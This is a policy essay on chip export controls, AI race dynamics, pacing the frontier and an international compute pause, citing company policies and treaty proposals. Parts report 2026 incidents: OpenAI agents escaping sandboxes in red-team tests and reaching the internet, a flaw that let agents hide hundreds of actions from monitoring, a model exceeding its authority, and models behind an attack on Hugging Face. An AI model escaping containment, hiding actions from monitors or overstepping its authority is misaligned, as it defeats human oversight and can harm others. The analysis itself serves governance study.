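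In an appendix, Anthropic says that if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as long as necessary to get that argument, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". "Highly capable" refers to AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

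Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and its own protections are weaker. If only one competitor adopts a better safety measure, and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. The remaining case, where a competitor is close behind and not every competitor is careful, is the most worrying one in the race models, and the appendix contains no promise to delay in that case.

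The policy doesn't say how many months make a lead significant, and it doesn't distinguish between American and Chinese competitors. Export controls could therefore bring the promise into effect only if Anthropic's nearest competitor were Chinese. Even if the controls set every Chinese developer back by ten years, Anthropic would have no duty to wait if it expected another American company to have a comparable model soon.

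Readers disagreed about how much had changed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change. The commenter is more convincing about what the commitments meant to readers, though Karnofsky is right that they were always revocable.

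According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic also made the change because it believed the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so could force a costly pause.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. In Version 3.4, dated 8 July, Anthropic keeps the clause about a significant lead and says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. After that summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their riskier work, although neither had a comfortable lead over the other. Some kinds of restraint evidently don't require a large lead, but those pauses covered only part of each company's work and came after something had gone wrong.

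### Whether the controls calm the race

Chip controls might also calm the race by making officials in Washington feel more secure. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials in a race could accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind a rival seemed worse. They add that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within one country, but that this is harder across borders. So if chip controls turned an international race into a domestic one, one government could tackle it.

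There is little sign that having fewer competitors has made the leaders more careful. After four years of controls, and with American models still ahead, President Trump was saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "Nothing else would matter". Critics of AI regulation, including the administration, still cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. American officials might have been more anxious without the controls, so these statements don't prove that the controls have no calming effect. But they are a reason to doubt that a lead of several months is enough to produce one.

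The controls are more likely to intensify the race on Beijing's side. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for a slower pace as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer attributes this reaction partly to fierce opposition to the idea of the United States containing China's economic development. A government that already suspects containment will find it easy to see an American safety proposal as more containment, particularly when it comes from companies that also want tighter chip controls.

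Being held back may also make Chinese developers less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a simplified AI race game developed AI less safely when they fell behind. Such players are a poor guide to how a national AI programme would behave, but the race models predict the same effect.

The controls probably increase both the gap (Δ) and the enmity (e) in the formula s = Δ / e. If the gap grows by a quarter and China's hostility to an American victory also grows by a quarter, the leader's level of safety stays the same. Nobody knows whether the gap or the hostility has grown faster since 2022. Trade and Taiwan also cause hostility between the two countries, so lifting the controls would not necessarily restore trust.

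China's attitude could change for reasons unrelated to chips. Singer expects that it may change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the two-country example with a clear frontrunner, the laggard races if it rates the harm from losing control at 2. If it rates that harm above 3.6, it pauses as long as the frontrunner does too. A frightening incident in a Chinese laboratory might raise China's estimate of the harm more than withholding any number of chips would.

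## Whether a lead gives time to slow down

A developer that wants to be careful can use a lead to slow down, spend the time on safety and still be in front, although a lead doesn't make anyone careful. This use of a lead is the best argument that chip control reduces the risk of misalignment at the leading developers, and Dario Amodei was its most prominent advocate in 2026.

### Amodei's proposal

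Amodei wants the leading developers to slow the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. They would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

He thinks a slowdown made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of the day could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong. He believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the danger.

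Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

China matters most at the second step, when democracies have slowed down and China may not have. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, "to give us the breathing room we need". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better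 protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

Situational Awareness warned in 2024, before Amodei's essay, that the risks would be greatest in a tight race, with both sides throwing caution aside. Amodei adds a plan for using the lead. He can accept that withholding chips from China does nothing to align an American model, because in his plan it only provides extra months, and the developers have to do the alignment work.

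### How many months a lead buys

Some simple arithmetic, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows how much time there might be. Measure capability in months of progress at normal speed, and suppose the leader is L months ahead. The leader slows to a fraction f of its normal speed while the rival continues at full speed. The gap then shrinks by 1 − f each month, so the rival draws level after

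L / (1 − f)

months. In that time the leader makes f × L / (1 − f) months' worth of progress. The difference between the two is the extra time the leader has gained, and it equals L whatever f is. This is the result for a lead of seven months, Epoch AI's average for the gap between American and Chinese models:

| Leader's speed | Months until the rival draws level | Months' worth of progress by the leader | Extra months gained |
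|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Half | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Three-quarters | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| Nine-tenths | 70 | 63 | 7 |

A gentle slowdown spreads the seven months over a longer period but doesn't add to them. Seven months is also well short of a year or two.

The sum looks better if the rival depends on copying. Suppose a share d of its progress comes from copying the leader, and this part slows down when the leader does. The rival's speed falls to 1 − d + df, the gap shrinks by (1 − d)(1 − f) each month, and the extra time becomes

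L / (1 − d)

If half of the rival's progress depends on copying, the leader gains 14 months instead of seven.

A more intuitive argument gives about the same number. Copying can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it, so a follower can only overtake a leader that has slowed down through its own work. In a December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it had to work alone. Both numbers assume that copying recovers about half of the lead, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. But the argument suggests that blocking distillation would help pacing less than one might expect. The visible lead would grow towards 14 months, but a leader that slowed down might have gained most of those months even without the block.

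Fourteen months is probably optimistic, because copying would not slow down at once. A follower that is seven months behind still has a backlog of the leader's models and published methods to learn from. If the backlog let it continue at full speed until it caught up, the leader would gain only seven months, and blocking distillation would then help much more. The true figure is probably between seven and 14 months. ChinaTalk's allowance for models that American labs haven't yet released would raise both ends of that range by about two months.

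The present lead might provide one extra year but probably not two. Tighter chip controls could lengthen it. If each halving of China's compute adds 3.25 months to the lead, as the Institute for Progress' figures imply, extending it from 14 months to 24 would take about three halvings, which would leave Chinese developers with an eighth of the compute they have now. Refusing to sell them new chips can't do that quickly, because it doesn't remove the chips already working in data centres.

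A sensible leader would also keep part of its lead. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the level of safety a leader can maintain is proportional to its lead, so it falls to zero when the rival draws level. A leader that used its whole lead would end up in the closest possible race, with more powerful systems than before. Keeping three of the seven months in reserve would leave between four and eight months of extra time.

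### Slower research or later releases

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might slow down. In one, the government or the companies limit what goes into AI research, for example by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate the work. In the other, companies build new models as fast as before but hold them back longer for testing.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because a leader that gives up compute loses less ground than one might expect. By the Institute for Progress' figures, giving up half of its compute would shorten the lead by about 3.25 months.

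But a cap on compute doesn't gain much time either. A developer with half the compute would reach each level of capability about 3.25 months later, and then continue at the same pace as before. To gain a full year, it would have to cut its compute to about a thirteenth, which is nearly as low as the Chinese level.

Restricting automated research might do more, because it would slow progress itself. If a restriction removed the entire 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic, f would be about 0.53, and a seven-month lead would last about 15 months. The leader would still gain only seven months unless its rival slowed down too, and the rival might be automating its own research.

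Delaying releases seems to use up much less of the lead. Suppose copying American models saves Chinese labs about six months, and American labs delay their releases by an extra six months. Chinese labs would then have to wait six months longer for new models to copy, so the gap may stay about the same. ChinaTalk suggests it might even widen.

Copying also seems to matter most in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software largely on its own. Anthropic disclosed in February that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had focused on this skill in its campaign to copy from Anthropic's models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic traced to Chinese labs. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still see the code it writes and many of its actions. The same skill helps a model hack computers and build its successor, so a delay would slow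 copying where it is most dangerous.

However, ChinaTalk doesn't count delayed release as pacing, because capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before. A longer wait before release would not have affected the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and it might give staff more time to use other dangerous models. Delay helps if pre-release tests lead the company to fix the model or shut it down. Otherwise, of the options, delay preserves the most lead but does the least about misalignment at the developer. ChinaTalk notes that companies could combine delayed release with limits on inputs, but those limits would use up some of the lead.

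### Whether safety costs much of the lead

Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that safety rules cost so little that they hardly affect the race. Laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report the results. METR and Apollo Research do similar tests on budgets that he estimates at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes that a company would spend $25 million on the same work, and guesses that training GPT-6 will cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. People at AI labs told him that the full cost, including staff and delay, might be nearer 1 percent of the cost of training. He adds another 1 percent for possible later requirements, such as outside audits. The total of 2 percent would reduce a tenfold American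 advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold.

At 3.25 months per doubling, that is a loss of about three days. Even if Alexander's estimate is ten times too low, the loss from rules of this kind would be about a month.

Testing and disclosure have little effect on a lead because they don't require anyone to slow down. But if a test found a serious fault and the developer spent a month fixing it before continuing, that could use up a seventh of a seven-month lead. Alexander gives a good answer to people who oppose testing and disclosure because of China. His argument is much less useful for judging whether the United States can wait for a year without losing its lead, and he notes that most people who want a full pause want China to pause too.

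In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) of the research organisation Forethought assumes that pacing is good for safety and examines how much it would harm American national security. He thinks the country's lead of a few months in models matters less than its advantage in compute, which he puts at nine to one. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and he estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. An American lab could therefore let its lead shrink, match the Chinese lab's speed with a fraction of its own compute, and use the rest for safety and security.

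If he is right, the leader could slow to the follower's pace and stay there for as long as it kept its chips, without using up its lead. That would make chip control more valuable than the simple arithmetic suggests, but there are two reasons for caution. First, American models have been about seven months ahead on average for years, and a research advantage of that size should have widened the gap if copying had not largely cancelled it. Less copying would be possible if both sides had equally good models, but spies could still steal methods and model weights, and Parrack himself says that the lead can't be relied on until labs are more secure. Second, his ratio of 3.5 between individual labs is far below the Institute for Progress' 16, and on the same conversion it would be worth less than six months.

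He also argues that even with models no better than China's, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. This is reassuring about military and economic strength, but if the models were misaligned, the United States would be running about nine times as many copies of a faulty system.

### How far ahead is far enough

In Washington, several people told Qian that stricter export controls and anti-distillation measures would put the United States further ahead, making it more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks American policy implies that a larger lead is always better.

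Chinese models have consistently trailed on benchmarks, yet people keep describing China as catching up or about to win. When the benchmarks favor the United States, they worry about some other Chinese advantage instead, so the lead would never seem large enough to allow a slowdown. Qian examines several of these advantages and finds they would matter little during a slowdown. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its AI companies are short of advanced chips and memory, and electricity can't replace those. Surveillance may give China a lot of data, but Chinese and American labs mostly start training on the same internet text.

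Qian's evidence about officials comes from conversations, so it can't show how a government would behave if its lead doubled. But advocates of pacing have given grounds for her complaint. Anthropic, for example, promises to delay some work while it has a "significant lead" but doesn't specify how many months that means. A government could answer Qian by committing in advance to, say, slow the largest training runs whenever its measured lead has stayed above six months for half a year. If it won't name any number, it is reasonable to doubt that it intends to use the lead for safety.

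How the lead grows also matters. A government can widen it by slowing China down or by speeding up its own developers. Qian lists speeding up developers, including through recursive self-improvement, among the obvious methods. Recursive self-improvement is one of the two dangers that led Amodei to call for a slower pace. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at once. The two aims are compatible if export controls slow China by more than American companies slow themselves. But anyone who wants to race can use the same argument for a larger lead and leave out the slowdown.

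### Using the time

Extra months reduce the risk only if developers spend them on safety and the work at least partly succeeds. Suppose the leader faces a 20 percent risk of catastrophe when it reaches some dangerous capability, and each additional year of safety work would halve that risk. Seven extra months would reduce it to about 13 percent, and 14 months to about 9 percent. Those would be large gains, even if nobody had solved alignment. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that present methods can't produce a safe superintelligence, extra time wouldn't reduce the risk unless the developer found different methods.

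In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws to limit the speed of AI progress. He also says that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how the company would find out if he were wrong. That is a serious gap, because a developer that misjudges its own systems might spend the extra time on the wrong problems and then carry on with more confidence. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is even larger than Amodei suggests and leaves room for reasonable precautions, so he doesn't see China as the obstacle.

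Embedded evaluators are supposed to check how companies use the time. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. If so, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a slower company is doing more safety work or is just slower.

Developers also have to decide when to use the lead, since they can spend each month of it only once. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that they should wait, because research on more capable models teaches them more about later, dangerous ones. But the longer they wait, the more damage an accident could do before they slow down. The pressure to keep going will probably grow too, because a small advantage in models will seem to matter more.

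### Resistance in Washington

President Trump and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead, but only Amodei wants to use some of the lead to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposed calls to slow AI development because he thought the United States could not risk losing its lead over China. The New Indian Express adds that within 72 hours of Amodei's essay, Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that nothing else would matter if China took the lead, which also makes it hard to justify giving up even a month.

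Government support matters because the seven-month lead over China is that of the American industry as a whole. A company that slows down alone may have much less time before another American company passes it. If they all slow down together, they can use the lead over China. But competitors that agree to limit their progress may break antitrust law, and Amodei wants a waiver, according to The New Indian Express.

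Leicht and Singer discuss other obstacles. Leicht says that companies first need a common standard for what counts as a paced developer, which could limit capabilities, compute or the share of resources that goes into new models. He doubts that Congress will act in time, and notes that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. He warns that nearly as much risk would remain if even one major developer refused to join.

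Singer points to a statement in which almost 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies call for tools to pace automated AI development. In November, Amodei said that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed at the end of September, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and a company can let auditors in without slowing down.

### What the companies did in 2026

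OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, mostly for days or weeks and in response to specific failures.

| Action | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same attack | Until 28 August |
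| Anthropic paused some of its riskier training | Its own incidents in hacking tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests | October release cancelled |

OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

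These triggers were accidents and bad test results, and none involved the size of the lead over China. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* give the fullest accounts of how the September pause ended, and neither mentions China. There is no sign that OpenAI first calculated how many months it could spare, though the lead may have made the decisions easier.

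OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, which would have used only about 12 percent of a seven-month lead even if China had gained a full day for each day of pause. They show that a developer can stop briefly without needing a large lead, but they don't test whether one would slow down for a year. Parrack is more hopeful, arguing that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace that avoided these setbacks might have taken little or no extra time overall. This seems plausible for a modest slowdown, but much less so for a year-long one.

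During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. According to The Tribune, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's systems, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. On 1 October it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models.

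Eleven days was thus enough to find and fix several weaknesses in containment, which supports Amodei's claim that developers can now make good use of extra time. But these fixes only made it harder for a misaligned agent to escape, and nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI changed what made its agents try. The fixes may also be incomplete. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

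## Using the chip supply to enforce an international pause

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks, and a company that stopped for a year would expect its competitors to overtake it. That worry would largely disappear if they all had to stop together. Governments might be able to enforce a joint halt through the chip supply, because the favoured developers depend on the same few factories as everyone else. If so, the strong form of the objection is wrong, because chip control could keep the leading developers from training systems they can't control, even though it wouldn't align any system.

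The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has written one of the most detailed plans. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They think that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that somebody elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years if only those two countries paused. The treaty is therefore meant to cover every country and would last until researchers had solved the critical problems of alignment, which could take decades.

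### What the treaty would require

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Companies may keep running existing models, but may not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 66 times the 10²⁴ limit and training Kimi K2 Thinking took about four times the limit, so the ban would constrain developers in both countries.

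Other plans are more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a threshold for an outright ban, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. GPT-5 needed about a fifteenth of the highest limit, so a developer could use far more compute than that without breaking the ban. Both plans with that limit would still require a licence above 10²⁵ operations. Whether a pause restrains the leading developers depends heavily on where the ban's threshold is set.

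Inspectors would track each new AI chip from manufacture through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work today, because few factories make the chips and their main components, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. TSMC's location in Taiwan complicates a treaty that China has to sign, but Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, even though Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

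Each country would also have 120 days to find and register the chips already on its territory, listing their location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

Within the same 120 days, owners would have to move every large cluster to a declared site. A cluster is large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that much computing power, but many universities and small companies do. Inspectors should be able to reach each site within about 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

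They would then check what the chips were doing. At first, inspectors would have constant physical access to the sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several methods. A data centre could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could repeat part of that work on a cluster both sides trusted to check the record. Owners could also limit the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer customers' queries but too little for the groups to train a large model together. If inspectors still weren't satisfied, they could have the chips switched off and verify that the chips stayed off.

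The plan is vaguest about how to respond to violations. The draft treaty begins with diplomacy and sanctions and lets members disrupt a dangerous project by other means if those fail. But the United States and China would be the founding members of the treaty's governing council, which decides by consensus, so neither could use it to punish the other. Each would gather its own intelligence and choose its own response, much as Washington and Moscow did under their arms treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten cover detection but don't say what response would deter a violation. A small country might well give in to joint American and Chinese pressure. If the United States or China cheated, the other would most likely respond by resuming training, which would end the pause.

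### What works now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table sorts the main ones by the job they would do in a treaty.

| Job | Usable now | Needs engineering but no new research | Needs research, or only an idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting new chips | Watching for new factories, analysing trade data | A registry that follows each chip | – |
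| Locating chips | Inspections, monitoring of electricity use | Software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays | Location checks built securely into the chip |
| Checking their use | Inspections, software that recognises training in cooperative data centres | The same software, made robust against cheating | Meters on the chip, cryptographic proof of what a developer trained |
| Enforcing limits | Export bans, cloud companies cutting off customers | Limits on the size of clusters | Off-switches in the chip, joint approval of training runs by several governments |

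The tools available now mostly depend on people visiting buildings or on companies cooperating. Software that recognises AI training has reached 95 percent accuracy, which means it would misjudge about 50 of every 1,000 jobs even without any cheating. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it.

The more automatic tools are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure controls on the chip itself, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Nvidia's H100 can already prove some facts about the software running on it, but Ansari reports that this feature doesn't yet work for jobs that span many chips, and the largest training runs span thousands.

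Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion in November 2024. They found that most of the approaches they surveyed needed years of work, but inspectors could often do the same job if governments gave them enough access. They also hoped that engineers could design and test a secure add-on processor for existing chips in less than two years. In April 2026, Ansari still listed such designs as having no working prototype.

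A treaty could start soon if both governments accepted foreign inspectors inside their best data centres. This would be risky, because an inspector who can tell what a chip is doing may also learn commercial or military secrets. Better technology would make verification less intrusive, and governments that refuse inspectors today might accept a sealed device that reports only whether a limit has been broken.

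A small group produced this literature, and most of it is by people who want a pause. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call their plan a "Compute Pause Button" and concede that some parts, especially those that require hardware changes, are not ready. They took most of the plan's eleven mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, so agreement between the two sources on which tools could work adds little independent evidence. Ansari isn't part of this group, but his ratings rely on many of the same papers.

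He does offer a useful standard for judging the hardware. Chips are good enough if most owners would lose more by tampering with them than by complying, and if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. They don't have to be tamper-proof, which no engineer could guarantee against a government that owns them. Nuclear safeguards also aim to detect cheating and can't physically prevent it.

### The chips already installed

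A ban on producing new chips would prevent developers from building ever larger clusters, but they could train new models on the existing clusters for years. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If they were all only as fast as an H100, and training used 40 percent of their theoretical speed, one percent of them could match GPT-5's estimated training compute in about ten days. To stop such training, a treaty has to control how developers use their chips.

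Enforcing a pause also requires finding the chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which relies on public sources, covers only 15 percent of the world total. Intelligence agencies can certainly do better, though outsiders can't say by how much.

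Scher and colleagues argue, contrary to some people's view, that old chips will still matter even if new and faster ones soon make up most of the world's computing power. The risk, they say, comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A hidden cluster big enough to train a dangerous model is a risk even if the monitored clusters are a hundred times bigger.

Large sites are fairly easy to find because they need so much power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one study, in which software that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that sites above this size are mostly detectable unless they are deliberately hidden, and that detection gets much harder below it. The table compares this limit with how long clusters of different sizes would take to train a model,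 again at 40 percent of theoretical speed.

| Cluster, in H100s | Ease of detection | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to match GPT-5's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable unless hidden | 3 days | 6 months |
| 1,000 | Difficult | 1 month | 5 years |
| 100 | Very difficult | 10 months | 53 years |
| 16 | Legal without monitoring | 5 years | 330 years |

So a cluster that satellites might miss could break the treaty's limit within a month, but would take years to match the compute of a leading model from 2025. The limit is deliberately well below the level that Scher and colleagues consider dangerous, so breaking it once would not be a catastrophe. The calculation leaves out the experiments that come before a large training run and the possibility of linking several small sites, which is difficult now but gets easier as methods improve. With present methods, a treaty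 could probably keep anyone from secretly building a frontier model, even if a fair number of small violations went undetected.

Scher and colleagues would let the monitored chips keep working, because people find today's models useful and would resist losing them. But a government that expelled the inspectors could then start a large training run almost at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They chose the less drastic plan partly because it is more likely to be accepted.

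### More capability from the same chips

Because training keeps getting more efficient, a fixed limit on compute gets weaker every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, after t years the same hardware can do what once took gᵗ times as much compute. After two years, that is nine times as much if g is 3, and 36 times as much if g is 6.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of progress that range from three to sixty times a year. They imply very different dates for when a model as capable as GPT-5 would fit under the treaty's limit. The dates below are counted from GPT-5's release in August 2025 and assume progress continues at the given rate.

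| Yearly gain | Gain in two years | When a GPT-5-level model fits under 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | Mid-2029 |
| 6 times | 36 times | End of 2027 |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | August 2026 |

The sixtyfold rate almost certainly overstates what would happen at the frontier during a halt. It measures how fast followers reach a capability that someone else already has, and followers can learn from the leader's outputs and published methods. Nobody could copy a model more capable than the best one in existence when the halt began. But even the slow rate is only an average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer (the design behind today's language models) reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, or around two years' progress at once. Another such jump could come with little warning.

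A halt might also slow efficiency gains. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and a ban on large runs would prevent them from testing whether small-scale results hold at large scale. It is unknown how much this would slow them. The treaty's compute limits don't restrict the number of small experiments, since any run below 10²² operations is allowed, and 16 H100s could complete one that size every few weeks.

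Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on such a slowdown, so their treaty also restricts research that would make general AI more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs contained no new methods. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but believe that a limit on compute alone would fail. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead lower the limit whenever tests showed that a model had reached the same level of capability with less compute. This would delay restrictions on research, but each reduction would extend the rules to smaller clusters, which inspectors struggle to find.

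AI systems that do research could undermine either plan. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress by working on better methods, without any large training run. Watching a few thousand human experts would then achieve much less. But automated researchers would still need chips to run experiments. METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress without faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic's compute was still growing. No developer has yet shown what automated researchers can achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

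### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, asks what would make it impossible for governments to restrain AI later, even if they all wanted to. Of the 15 developments he identifies, he judges five almost impossible for governments to reverse, including continued efficiency gains and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. Six others, such as the spread of chips to places nobody tracks, would be difficult to reverse. He considers the remaining four reversible, and three of those are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspections, and a lack of credible enforcement.

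These judgements come from one researcher, who gives no probabilities, but the pattern is plausible. A government can change its position on inspectors within a week, whereas nobody can withdraw a training method once it is published. If the pattern holds, it is a mistake to wait for political agreement before starting technical preparation, because the agreement might come too late to use.

A pause would be harder to enforce once a leading developer had trained a dangerous model. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte. Barnett sees no way for a developer to prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. Monitoring would then have to cover the everyday use of small clusters as well as large training runs.

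His broad definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that can substantially help develop a directly harmful system, and models that someone could modify to do so. The unreleased models that are speeding up Anthropic's research might already meet this definition, or come close. The MIRI treaty assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep running. A treaty signed after the attack on Hugging Face would have stopped OpenAI from training a more capable successor, but OpenAI could have kept running the models that carried out the attack unless the treaty also controlled the use of existing models.

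Barnett recommends measures that stop well short of a halt. Governments should find out where large stocks of chips are, require new chips to report their location, and pay for research on monitoring. Under his proposal, small buyers would get fewer chips and could instead rent computing power from large data centres, which inspectors could find more easily. Governments should also require developers to report new capabilities and serious incidents, and could place permanent inspectors with them, as American nuclear regulators do at power stations.

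Even people who doubt that a pause will ever be necessary have reason to support these steps, because most of them would also help to enforce export controls or limits that a country set for its own companies. Barnett says nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to recognise the point of no return before passing it, so he concludes that governments should act early. A sceptic could reply that the same argument would justify almost any precaution at any time. The argument is more persuasive for cheap measures, such as a chip registry, than for expensive ones.

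### Export controls and a future treaty

The present controls on China both help and hurt the prospects of a future pause. They help by limiting how many countries hold large amounts of compute. Scher and Thiergart note that this means fewer governments have to agree to inspections. Barnett supports controls on chipmaking equipment for a similar reason, since any additional country with advanced factories might refuse to let its production be counted.

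Controls also give the United States something to offer. Under the MIRI draft, only members may own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so a country that stayed out would lose its supply. The United States could offer China a similar deal now, selling it more chips if they went to declared sites with inspectors. But Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy the H200 suggests that it doesn't value access to American chips above everything else.

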